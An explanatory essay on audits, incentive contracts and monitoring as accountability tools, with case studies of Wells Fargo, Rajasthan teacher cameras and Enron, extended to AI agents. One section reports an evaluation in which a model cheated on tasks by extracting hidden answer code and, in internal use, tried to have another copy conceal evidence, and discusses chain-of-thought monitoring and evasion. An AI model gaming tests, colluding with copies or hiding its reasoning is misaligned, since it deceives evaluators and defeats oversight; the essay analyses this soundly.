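# Audits, contracts and monitoring as ways to hold people, companies and AI systems to account

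## How a decision-maker can be held to account when its reasoning cannot be seen

People and organisations make decisions that affect others, who can rarely see how those decisions were made. A lender turns down an application, a manager passes over a candidate, or a company judges a product safe enough to sell. Societies have long used audits, contracts and monitoring to hold such decision-makers to account. An auditor checks records, claims or behaviour against a stated standard and writes a report. The parties to a contract attach payments, penalties or rights to events that both can observe. A monitor watches conduct as it happens. All three methods work without access to the decision-maker's mind. Companies and governments now hand some of the same decisions to AI systems, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how well these methods work for them.

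Asking decision-makers to explain their reasoning is less reliable than one might expect. People lie when the truth would hurt them, and they also give sincere accounts that are wrong. The standard reference on such mistaken accounts is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites it for the claim that people may not know why they chose as they did, even when they feel sure, and that they often put the rationale together afterwards. In a discrimination case, an employer may therefore testify in good faith to a screening rule he never applied.

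In a company, there may be no single person who can give a full account of a decision. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls this the problem of many hands. The organisation's conduct results from what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A policy passes through several people and committees, the people who proposed it leave, and their successors follow rules whose origin they do not know.

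### Secrecy, complexity and inherent opacity

Opacity means that outsiders cannot observe how someone, or something, reached a decision. It has different causes, which call for different remedies.

The simplest obstacle is secrecy, where somebody knows the reasons and withholds them, as a lender does when it treats its scoring formula as a trade secret. A court order or a disclosure duty can fix this. Disclosure alone is not enough when the reasoning is complex, because a reader may lack the time or skill to follow hundreds of interacting rules. Experts, good documentation or a simpler design will help. Opacity is inherent when nobody has an explanation to disclose.

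Human judgement and neural networks are both partly opaque in this last way. A neural network is made of many simple units joined by links, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts these weights to improve the outputs, so no one writes the rule the network ends up following. The company that trained it can print out every weight and still be unable to say why the network refused a particular applicant, though researchers allowed to examine the network's internals can partly explain the decision.

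A commercial system can be opaque for all these reasons at once, so publishing its code may achieve little. Kleinberg and colleagues go a little too far, however, when they call it mathematically impossible to determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, without running it. No general method can work for every program, but proofs about particular programs are possible. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, give encryption as a case where people trust a system because of such proofs. Nothing comparable exists for the general behaviour of a large neural network, but many automated decisions don't involve one. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points to simpler models such as decision trees, whose steps a person can follow, and suggests that critics may overestimate the problem even for complicated models.

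An opaque system can still be useful. According to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), the philosopher Paul Humphreys recognised about thirty years ago that a network can be a source of knowledge even if it is an inscrutable matrix of numbers. But a system's usefulness depends on its outputs as a whole, and a good average does not tell a loan applicant whether the lender was wrong to refuse her.

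### What accountability requires

Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, his word for the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough. He avoids the word "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward actors, and because an ombudsman with no power to fine can still be very effective in obtaining redress.

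The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Transparency alone does not qualify, since an organisation can publish documents that no particular forum ever examines. Issuing orders in advance is a form of control, but it does not require anyone to answer for their actions. A developer that voluntarily posts a safety report on its website, addressed to no one in particular, has informed the public but has not become accountable to it.

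The forum has often delegated a task to the actor, which makes the forum a principal and the actor its agent. Voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and those given a task answer to whoever gave it to them. Courts and professional tribunals, however, hold people to account without having delegated anything to them.

Every principal faces the problem of hidden action: it cannot see what the agent does and has to infer it from results, which also depend on luck. For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to be always careful or always careless, and that careful work goes wrong 20% of the time and careless work 40%. One bad result raises the chance that the agent is careless from 50% to 67%, which is weak grounds for dismissal. Five bad results in a row raise it to 97%. A principal can therefore judge an agent by repeated results without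 seeing its reasoning, if it can tolerate that many failures.

To attribute a harm to someone, a forum needs an identified actor, a standard, evidence that the actor fell short of it, and a consequence that can be imposed on the actor.

Identifying who is responsible is hard when many people contribute to a decision. Bovens lists four options for whom a forum can hold responsible: the organisation itself, its head on behalf of everyone below, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each person for their own contribution. He thinks the last is by far the most morally adequate, but it is also the most demanding, because the forum has to find out who did what. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites four difficulties that software adds, which Helen Nissenbaum identified two decades earlier: many people design and operate a system, everyone treats bugs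 as inevitable, the computer is easy to blame, and developers refuse to answer for their products.

Accountability depends as much on the standard applied as on which decision-maker is judged. American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes how the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's scores with what later happened and found that it had wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. The disparity followed mathematically from the difference in arrest rates and a design requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Access to the software would not settle whether the designers did wrong, because that depends on which kind of equality they owed.

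Courts vary in how much evidence they require before they make a decision-maker explain a decision. According to Doshi-Velez and Kortz, a plaintiff in most American discrimination cases must first offer some evidence of intentional bias. But in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to shift the burden to the decision-maker.

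### Audit, contract and monitoring compared

The mechanisms differ in when someone looks, what that person sees and who pays if it is bad.

| Mechanism | When someone observes | What that person observes | Who bears the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Usually after the fact, at intervals | Records, claims or a sample of behaviour, compared with a stated standard | The party checked, if somebody acts on the report |
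| Contract | When an agreed event happens or falls due | Events that both parties can verify and a court can confirm | Whichever party accepted the risk when it signed |
| Monitoring | During the conduct, continuously or repeatedly | Actions as they happen | The party watched, whom a supervisor can correct or stop |

Auditors seldom punish anyone. Bovens notes that public audit offices can expose waste but usually have to leave enforcement to parliament, which puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. A contract provides no way to observe whether the agreed event took place, so someone must still establish that it did, and tying pay to a measured event creates other problems. Of the three, only monitoring can interrupt a harm in progress, but someone must be paying attention and have the authority to intervene.

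Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish internal audits of AI systems, which a company's own team carries out, from external audits by independent parties. Internal audits help developers improve a product, but outsiders tend not to believe them, partly because they rarely see the results. The chapter also distinguishes auditability from explainability. An auditor can assess a system that nobody can explain, as long as there are documents, logs and traceable data to work from. Still, Verma and colleagues count the lack of explainability among the main technical obstacles to auditing.

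Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that testing can establish trust in a system without any view of its internals. He treats trust as a kind of contract, though not a legally enforceable one. The user specifies the inputs the system will meet, the tasks it must perform on them, and a pass-or-fail test of success. The system's trustworthiness is the probability that it will pass, given the evidence about its behaviour so far. Shen holds that being able to run the system at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while understanding its inner logic is neither necessary nor sufficient. He points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

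The argument holds for a fixed tool with a well-defined job. It requires that the tester can draw inputs like those the system will receive in use, and that the same input always gives the same output. An outsider who only queries a company's online service can't control the randomness in the outputs or which version of the model produces them. Shen concedes that users who cannot fully specify the contract, or who have no data from real use, must infer behaviour from indirect evidence, and that interpretability has advantages in those cases.

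### When the threat of a penalty works

Evidence changes conduct only if something follows from it. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain g, that an inspector catches the breach with probability p, and that the penalty is F. A wrongdoer who keeps the gain either way and cares only about the average outcome expects to lose pF. The threat therefore deters when

pF > g, or equivalently p > g/F.

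If a wrongdoer gains 100 and faces a fine of 500, the chance of detection must exceed 0.2 for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. A small company or an employee with modest savings may be able to pay only 150, in which case the chance must exceed 0.67. If the wrongdoer can pay less than 100, the fine will not outweigh the gain even when detection is certain.

If inspectors also penalise compliant parties by mistake, with probability q, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q)F > g. In the earlier example, the agent's work goes wrong 40% of the time when careless and 20% of the time when careful, so a principal who fines every bad result has p = 0.4 and q = 0.2. If carelessness saves the agent 100, a fine of 500 falls just short, because it raises the expected penalty for carelessness by exactly 100. Better evidence would deter carelessness more here than a few extra inspections of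 the same quality.

If nobody can penalise the actor, F is zero and no value of p satisfies the inequality. An AI agent, a software system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, is in roughly this position because it owns nothing and has no career to lose. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, which may well remove the fault after the event, but it would be rash to assume that the prospect influences the system beforehand. The penalty therefore has to fall on someone else, such as the developer, the company that deploys the system or the person who instructed it. The inequality then applies to them, with g standing for whatever they save by skipping a test or a safeguard.

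Strict liability already lets courts hold a decision-maker to account without examining its reasons. As Doshi-Velez and Kortz explain, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages from the manufacturer without showing how it made the design decision. The rule is meant to put the burden of testing on the party with the money and expertise to do it.

### Whether AI faces a stricter standard than people

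In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that worries about opaque AI overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. They object to proposals such as that of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a full and satisfactory explanation. No judge could meet that standard if "full" means an account of the decision-maker's inner workings. Judges give reasons in terms of facts, aims and the weight of different factors, and appeal courts rarely overrule a trial judge's impression of a witness. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the same sort of reasons from machines. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had driven less at night. They think the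 standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, but would allow a stricter standard for AI if it becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people are.

Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues' view that people judge algorithms more harshly than people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

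The argument for holding AI systems and people to the same standard of transparency seems right as an objection to demanding complete inner explanations. It is weaker as a case for treating them equally overall, because the brief reasons people give were never the only thing that made their opacity tolerable. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human opacity is at least stable and similar from one person to the next, so people know roughly what to expect. AI systems change quickly and are built from different data and for different goals. They may satisfy their instructions in ways no person would have considered, or discriminate in ways nobody has learned to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, in two kinds of situation. Hill asserts that human judgement is uniform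 more than he demonstrates it, and his point might equally support more testing instead of more explanation. But it does show that a person and an AI system can be equally transparent and still pose different risks.

The other difference is that human officials who give thin reasons still risk dismissal or disgrace. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives. This is plausible for a program that outputs a risk score, but less so for a system that pursues goals over many steps. The argument also overlooks the developer, whose motives can lead them astray like anyone else's.

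Doshi-Velez and Kortz examine when existing law requires people to explain their decisions. Broadly, the decision must have affected someone else, there must be some use in knowing whether it was wrong, and there must be a reason to suspect that it was. Even then, practice varies. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. When courts do want an explanation, they want to know which factors counted and whether changing one of them would have changed the result. An investigator can often find that out without learning the company's trade secrets, for example by submitting the same loan application twice with only the applicant's race changed and comparing the answers.

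"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" concludes that, for now, AI systems should meet about the same standard of explanation as people. An investigator can test a system by changing one factor in a case and checking whether the decision changes. This works best when the relevant factors are few and named in advance. It is harder with a photograph, because the investigator needs a second face that differs only in sex. A system may also infer race or age from shopping data that mentions neither, and an investigator cannot test for a factor that nobody recorded. A fluent rationale from the system itself is not a substitute for testing. Hill warns that an AI system, like a person, can produce plausible reasons after the fact while the actual process goes unexamined.

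Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator with access can test them in ways she cannot test a hiring manager's memory. They distinguish the screener, which scores each candidate, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from past data. If a company's system selects fewer women, the investigator can check what outcome the trainer was set to predict and which data it used or left out, then rerun individual applications with one feature changed. These checks let her distinguish between a badly chosen objective, a biased input and a difference that existed before anyone applied.

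This approach depends on records, and the same paper says that companies must store the training data and other components for examination. It warns that without such safeguards, detection could become harder than it is now. The approach is also better suited to systems trained to predict one stated outcome. If a recruiter sorts applications with a general-purpose language model, the investigator has no hiring objective to inspect, though she can still test the model by varying the applications.

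Kroll denies that any software is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose it for a purpose and had reasons, good or bad, for thinking it would work. An investigator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to deploy a system it cannot analyse. His argument is persuasive about responsibility, since it keeps the people who deploy a system from using its opacity as an excuse, but it is less persuasive about knowledge. Design documents record what the developers intended, which may be a poor guide to what a model will do next when people use it for thousands of purposes. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand and that no audit can guarantee to uncover them completely. He also accepts that a system can stay opaque in practice even when all the necessary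 data are available, because the authorities who ought to act on the data do not.

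## What happens when pay depends on what can be measured: Wells Fargo and the Rajasthan schools

A principal who cannot watch an agent at work can pay for results instead. The simplest contract of this kind is

pay = a + b × x,

where a is a fixed wage, x is a measured result such as sales or days attended, and b is what the agent earns for each extra unit of x. A salaried clerk has b = 0. A fine for a bad result, as in the condition for deterrence, is the same contract with a negative b.

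Raising b gives the agent more reason to work, but it also makes the agent's income depend more on luck. Suppose that x is the agent's effort e plus random noise with variance σ², that effort costs the agent ce²/2, and that r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The agent works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which gives e = b/c. The agent also wants compensation of rb²σ²/2 for the uncertainty, which the principal has to cover through the fixed wage. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, the best rate is

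b = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

If the measure has no noise, the agent should receive the full value of each unit of effort. If rcσ² = 1, the agent should receive half. The share falls towards zero as luck accounts for more of the measured result, so a principal with a very noisy measure does best to pay something close to a fixed salary.

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which measures belong in such a contract. Under his informativeness principle, pay should depend on an additional measure whenever it reveals something about the agent's effort that the existing measures do not. Rainfall belongs in the contract of a manager who sells umbrellas, although she cannot make it rain, because it helps the owner separate her effort from her luck. Tying her pay to a coin toss would add risk and reveal nothing about her effort. The principle does not by itself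 justify tying pay to more measures in most jobs, because they require several kinds of effort and the agent in Holmström's model makes only one.

### When only one of two tasks is measured

Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the agent several tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a bank clerk will put in ten units of effort a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides them. He can open accounts, which the bank counts, or find out what customers need, which it cannot. The value to the bank is the two amounts of effort multiplied together, so either task is worthless without the other.

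| Effort on opening accounts | Effort on customers' needs | Value to the bank | Clerk's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | a + 5b |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | a + 8b |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | a + 10b |

The clerk earns the most by spending all his effort on opening accounts, whether b is a hundred dollars or one cent, and the bank then gets nothing of value. If b = 0, he has no reason to refuse an even split of his effort. The bank therefore does best to pay him a salary and tell him how to divide his time.

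This extreme outcome depends on the clerk's indifference. If he gets satisfaction worth s from each unit of effort he spends on customers' needs, a bonus below s changes nothing. The bank could also find a measure for the second task and pay the same rate for both. But if that measure is very noisy, a strong incentive makes the clerk's pay depend on luck, and the bank may have to keep both rates low. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the job well.

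### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, put its branch staff under a contract much like the clerk's. Its Community Bank, which ran the branches, tried to sell existing customers as many additional products as possible. Four of the bank's independent directors later investigated the results with a law firm, and the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes targets that insiders called "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Managers circulated daily rankings and based bonuses and promotions partly on sales. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for eleven and $800 for thirteen.

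These are small sums, and the reason employees most often gave for breaking the rules was pressure from managers, not the bonus. Some supervisors called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a target. The b in their contract therefore included much more than the bonus.

Many employees did more than neglect the unmeasured task. According to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, they forged signatures and opened accounts in customers' names without permission. They also changed customers' contact details so that customers would not learn of the accounts and the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys.

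The bank also tracked the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. This funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and from 2010 a district manager with a rate under 85% risked a smaller bonus. The measure was worth adding under the informativeness principle, because a customer who never uses an account probably did not want it. But employees could raise the rate by moving a customer's money from an old account into the new one, a practice that became known as simulated funding. This made the rate less informative about whether customers wanted their new accounts.

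In a 2004 email, Carrie Tolstedt, who would run Wells Fargo's Community Bank from 2007, criticised banks whose products encouraged the wrong sales behaviour. She wrote that anyone who then rewarded staff for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". Wells Fargo's directors concluded that she did not follow her own advice.

According to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo's Sales-Scandal Tally Grows to Around 3.5 Million Accounts*, the bank's count of potentially unauthorised accounts rose from 2.1 million to 3.5 million when it changed its method and added two earlier years. The larger figure is about 2% of the more than 165 million accounts reviewed.

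Every branch had sales targets, so it is hard to show that the targets caused the misconduct. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and fell after the bank slowed the growth of its targets. But by then the bank was also paying more attention to the problem. January offers a better comparison because a sales campaign raised the daily targets that month. Every year from 2008, the January funding rate was below the monthly average.

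### Who took the blame

Wells Fargo first blamed its junior employees. It dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016 but kept its sales targets. In 2013 John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned that dismissals for such violations amounted to 1% of the workforce, and he and other leaders took this as proof that the vast majority of employees behaved well. But the figure covered only the people the bank had caught, and a similar share lost their jobs every year. The internal auditors found most of the relevant controls effective and did not think it was their job to ask why so many employees were breaking the rules. The board learned the total number of dismissals only from the settlements with regulators in September 2016.

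Wells Fargo later took back more than $180 million in pay from executives, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt (Wells Fargo, 2017). Nearly half of what those two lost was share awards that had not yet vested, and cancelling such awards is easier than recovering money already paid out.

In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the criminal case if the bank met certain conditions for three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, obtained $500 million of that sum. SEC (2020) accused the bank of misleading shareholders about the success of its cross-selling. According to the SEC's order, the figures the bank gave shareholders included unauthorised accounts, so they were relying on the same corrupted measure as the managers.

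Stumpf and Tolstedt also paid penalties to the federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Stumpf paid $17.5 million in 2020 and Tolstedt paid $17 million in 2023. Three other former executives appealed their penalties and paid little or nothing. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) ordered one of them, the former risk officer Claudia Russ Anderson, to pay $10 million after finding that she had failed to challenge the incentive scheme credibly. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she settled without paying anything, and the other two, both auditors, paid $150,000 between them of an original $8.5 million.

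The directors' report has an obvious weakness because its writers sat on the board that had overseen the bank. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) criticises it as only nominally independent and notes that it came out two weeks before the shareholders' meeting. However, the directors' findings on the cause of the misconduct match what the bank admitted to prosecutors three years later, so they deserve more trust than the directors' judgement of the board's own failings.

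### Dated photographs in Rajasthan

Paying for a measured result can also work as the principal intends. In *Incentives Work* (2012), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan tested such a contract in village schools in Rajasthan, India. The charity Seva Mandir ran these schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent. In August 2003, before the experiment, researchers made unannounced visits and found 44% of teachers absent. The charity threatened persistent absentees with dismissal but very rarely carried out the threat.

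Seva Mandir picked 60 of 120 schools at random for the new contract. Seven schools closed before it began, which left 57 schools with the contract and 56 for comparison. Teachers in the first group received cameras with a tamper-proof date and time function, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. As Duflo and colleagues explain, a day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. For d valid days in a month, a teacher earned, in rupees,

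pay = 500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10).

Teachers received the minimum of 500 rupees if they came for ten days or fewer, and 50 rupees more for each day after that. A teacher who came for 20 days received 1,000 rupees, the same as teachers in the comparison schools received no matter how often they came.

A separate team visited both groups once a month without warning. Over 30 months, the teacher absence rate was 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. By February 2006, 26% of pupils in the camera schools had moved on to government schools, compared with 16% in the other group.

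Teachers did not seem to turn up and then do little, which the multitask theory gives reason to fear. Visitors recorded whether the teacher was in the classroom, had used the blackboard and was speaking to pupils, and found no significant difference between the groups. These are crude measures, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge, but the test scores support the same conclusion. Faking was also uncommon. The researchers had both photographs and a visit for 1,337 days, and the teacher was missing between two valid photographs on only 4% of them.

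Every teacher with a camera also had the new pay rule, so the experiment could not directly separate the effect of the money from the effect of daily observation. To distinguish them, Duflo and colleagues compared attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. A teacher who has missed too many days to reach the bonus gains nothing by coming in on the last day of the month, but the count starts again the next day. Such teachers were 46 percentage points more likely to attend at the start of the new month, while those already earning the bonus showed no similar jump. The cameras recorded both days, so the money must have mattered. Four years after the start, attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72% compared with 61% in the others, though the gap had narrowed.

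A similar scheme for government nurses in the same state failed. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster describe it in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008). Seva Mandir recorded whether nurses were present at rural health centres, and the government promised to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved a great deal at first. Then the local health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and eighteen months after the scheme began, it no longer had any effect.

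### Why the teachers' contract worked

In Rajasthan, the two schemes differed mainly in who applied the rule. Seva Mandir recorded the teachers' attendance and paid them. It also recorded the nurses' attendance, but the nurses' employer could excuse their absences. These exemptions brought b, the effect of recorded attendance on pay, close to zero, however accurate the attendance record x was.

Wells Fargo did enforce its targets, but its staff could fake the measure by opening accounts for customers who had never asked for them. The Rajasthan schools used dated photographs of the teacher with eight pupils, which are hard to produce unless the teacher comes to school.

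The measured task also affected the rest of the job differently in the two cases. A teacher has to be at school before she can teach, and once she was there, teaching took little extra effort. A banker who spent time finding out what a customer needed had less time to sell, and might learn that the customer needed nothing. Finally, any teacher could earn the bonus by coming to work, whereas Wells Fargo's managers set targets that they expected half of the regions to miss. Some bankers may have been able to meet them only by cheating.

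### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Developers use something similar to an incentive contract when they train AI systems by reinforcement learning. A reward function scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that does not specify what the parties want in every situation.

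Contracts between people are nearly always incomplete, but law, custom and common sense supply many of the missing terms. A worker told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if nobody mentioned it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build systems that fill such gaps the way people do, because no designer can write a complete reward function.

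The bank clerk's problem also arises in training an AI system, and in some ways it is worse. The clerk may care about his customers, and because he dislikes risk, the bank has a reason to keep b low. A system in training has no income to lose, so its developer doesn't have that reason. Any concern for the unmeasured task has to come from earlier training or from the reward function.

### Incentives, monitoring and penalties for AI agents

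*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the usual remedies for hidden action are weaker when an AI agent does the work. Bonuses and fines do not influence software that does not value money, and software designed to value its own money would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. People will struggle to monitor AI agents that work at great speed and scale. They could use other AI agents as monitors, but those may fail in the same ways. A company that depends on an AI agent may also find it expensive to switch the agent off.

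Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to cause harm through incompetence, while people tend to cause it through disloyalty. This fits a customer-service system that misstates a company's policy, but it fits some newer models less well.

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by setting the model tasks of various lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected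 answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. After discarding the attempts, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tests are reliable.

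A model that can find and extract a hidden answer does not lack competence, so Kolt's distinction is of little help here. The behaviour is more like simulated funding, since it raises the measured result without the work that the result was supposed to indicate. Training may have caused it, because a developer that rewards a model for passing tests may well teach it to pass them by any means. But METR did not study how OpenAI had trained the model, and it believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

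METR's findings on monitoring are more encouraging than Kolt's argument. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model extensively and found several kinds of misconduct, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR thinks it helped that OpenAI does not train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working. If OpenAI punished suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway, much as bankers learned to make unused accounts look used. The reasoning is more likely to remain useful as evidence if no reward depends on it.

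This success may not last. METR warns that if future models misbehave less openly, they may have learned to evade detection, and that outside testing before release cannot rule this out. It also says its own work should not be treated as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Contracts with the companies that can pay

A training reward can correct a fault in an AI system but can't compensate a customer harmed by it. The customer needs a contract with the developer or the company that deploys the system, since either can pay damages. For example, a business that hires an AI agent to process invoices could hold back part of the fee whenever the error rate in a sample of the agent's work exceeds an agreed limit.

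Under a contract of this kind, the developer faces the same temptations as a banker with a sales target. If a customer paid in proportion to time horizon, the developer of GPT-5.6 Sol would earn at least 23 times as much if cheating counted as success rather than failure. It would have little reason to stop the cheating unless the contract excluded it. If the customer paid for the score on a fixed list of questions, the developer could train the model on that list.

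The teachers' contract suggests a better design. Each month, the customer could draw a fresh sample of finished work without notice and have it checked by someone with no stake in the result. This is feasible for invoices, because an expert can tell whether an invoice is right. It is much harder when a company asks an AI agent to run an online shop, where good decisions can lose money and harmful ones can look profitable for months. According to the multitask theory, a fixed fee is better if the customer can measure only a small part of what it wants. The developer's incentive to prevent harm then has to come from liability.

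## Who pays the auditor: Arthur Andersen and the pollution audits of Gujarat

A customer who has samples of finished work checked each month needs a checker with no stake in the result. Most professional auditors have a stake, because the company they check chooses and pays them. If they report bad news, the company can hire someone more lenient next year. This arrangement contributed to the famous audit failure at the American energy company Enron. A decade later, economists working in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else picks and pays the auditor.

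### What a financial audit does

A company's managers write its accounts, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The auditors look for material errors, which are errors large enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit. The unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo fell far below it, since customers paid a few million dollars in fees on them while the bank earned more than $20 billion a year. An honest and competent audit of the bank's financial statements could therefore have missed the scandal.

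Auditors first judge where a material error is most likely, for example where managers have to estimate the value of assets that nobody trades. They then test the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or correct errors, such as a rule that the employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. They also test the figures themselves by counting stock, asking banks to confirm balances, and comparing a sample of recorded sales with invoices and delivery notes.

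At the end of the audit, the auditors write an opinion. In a clean opinion, they state that the accounts are fair in all material respects. If they disagree with the accounts or cannot get enough evidence, they can qualify their opinion, reject the accounts or decline to give an opinion. A clean opinion offers reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Investors see the opinion but almost none of the work behind it, so they face the problem of hidden action with the auditor as well as the company.

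Auditors plan their tests with a formula called the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × DR.

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such an error arises. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. The auditor can only estimate IR and CR, but she can lower DR by testing more.

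Suppose that inherent risk is 0.8, control risk is 0.5 and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 0.05. Detection risk may then be at most

0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125,

so her tests must catch at least seven out of eight errors that get past the controls. If 5% of the company's invoices are wrong, a random sample of n invoices will miss all of them with a probability of about 0.95ⁿ. A sample of 41 brings this below 0.125. If the company had no working controls, CR would be 1, detection risk could be at most 0.0625, and she would need 55.

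This calculation assumes that an auditor who picks out a false invoice will recognise it, which a competent forger tries to prevent. It also assumes that she reports what she finds. If she keeps quiet about a share h of the material errors she detects, the chance of a misleading clean opinion becomes

IR × CR × (DR + (1 − DR) × h).

With the same figures and h = 0.2, the risk rises from 5% to 12%. Extra testing can't bring it back to 5%, because the risk would still be 8% even if she found every error.

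### Enron's auditor

Enron moved debts and losses into partnerships it had set up, and left those partnerships out of its accounts. The rules allowed this if outside investors had put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital and stood to lose it. Some of Enron's partnerships failed this test. In November 2001 the company corrected its accounts back to 1997, which removed more than $500 million of reported profit. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

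Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. An investigation by Enron's board, led by the law professor William Powers, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships that later brought Enron down, so Andersen was auditing transactions it had helped design. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen took him off Enron matters early in 2001 after Enron complained about him.

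Andersen as a whole had a strong reason to protect its reputation, since Enron's $52 million was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion and a scandal could destroy the firm. But the people who dealt with Enron worked in the Houston office, where one huge client mattered a great deal to their careers. There is some evidence that the problem was local. Earlier research by Gopal Krishnan and Gnanakumar Visvanathan found more signs of manipulated earnings among clients of Andersen's Houston office than among those of its large competitors in the same city.

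In October 2001, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was looking into Enron, an Andersen lawyer reminded the team auditing Enron of the firm's policy on discarding documents. The team shredded papers and deleted emails in large quantities until 9 November, the day after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002.

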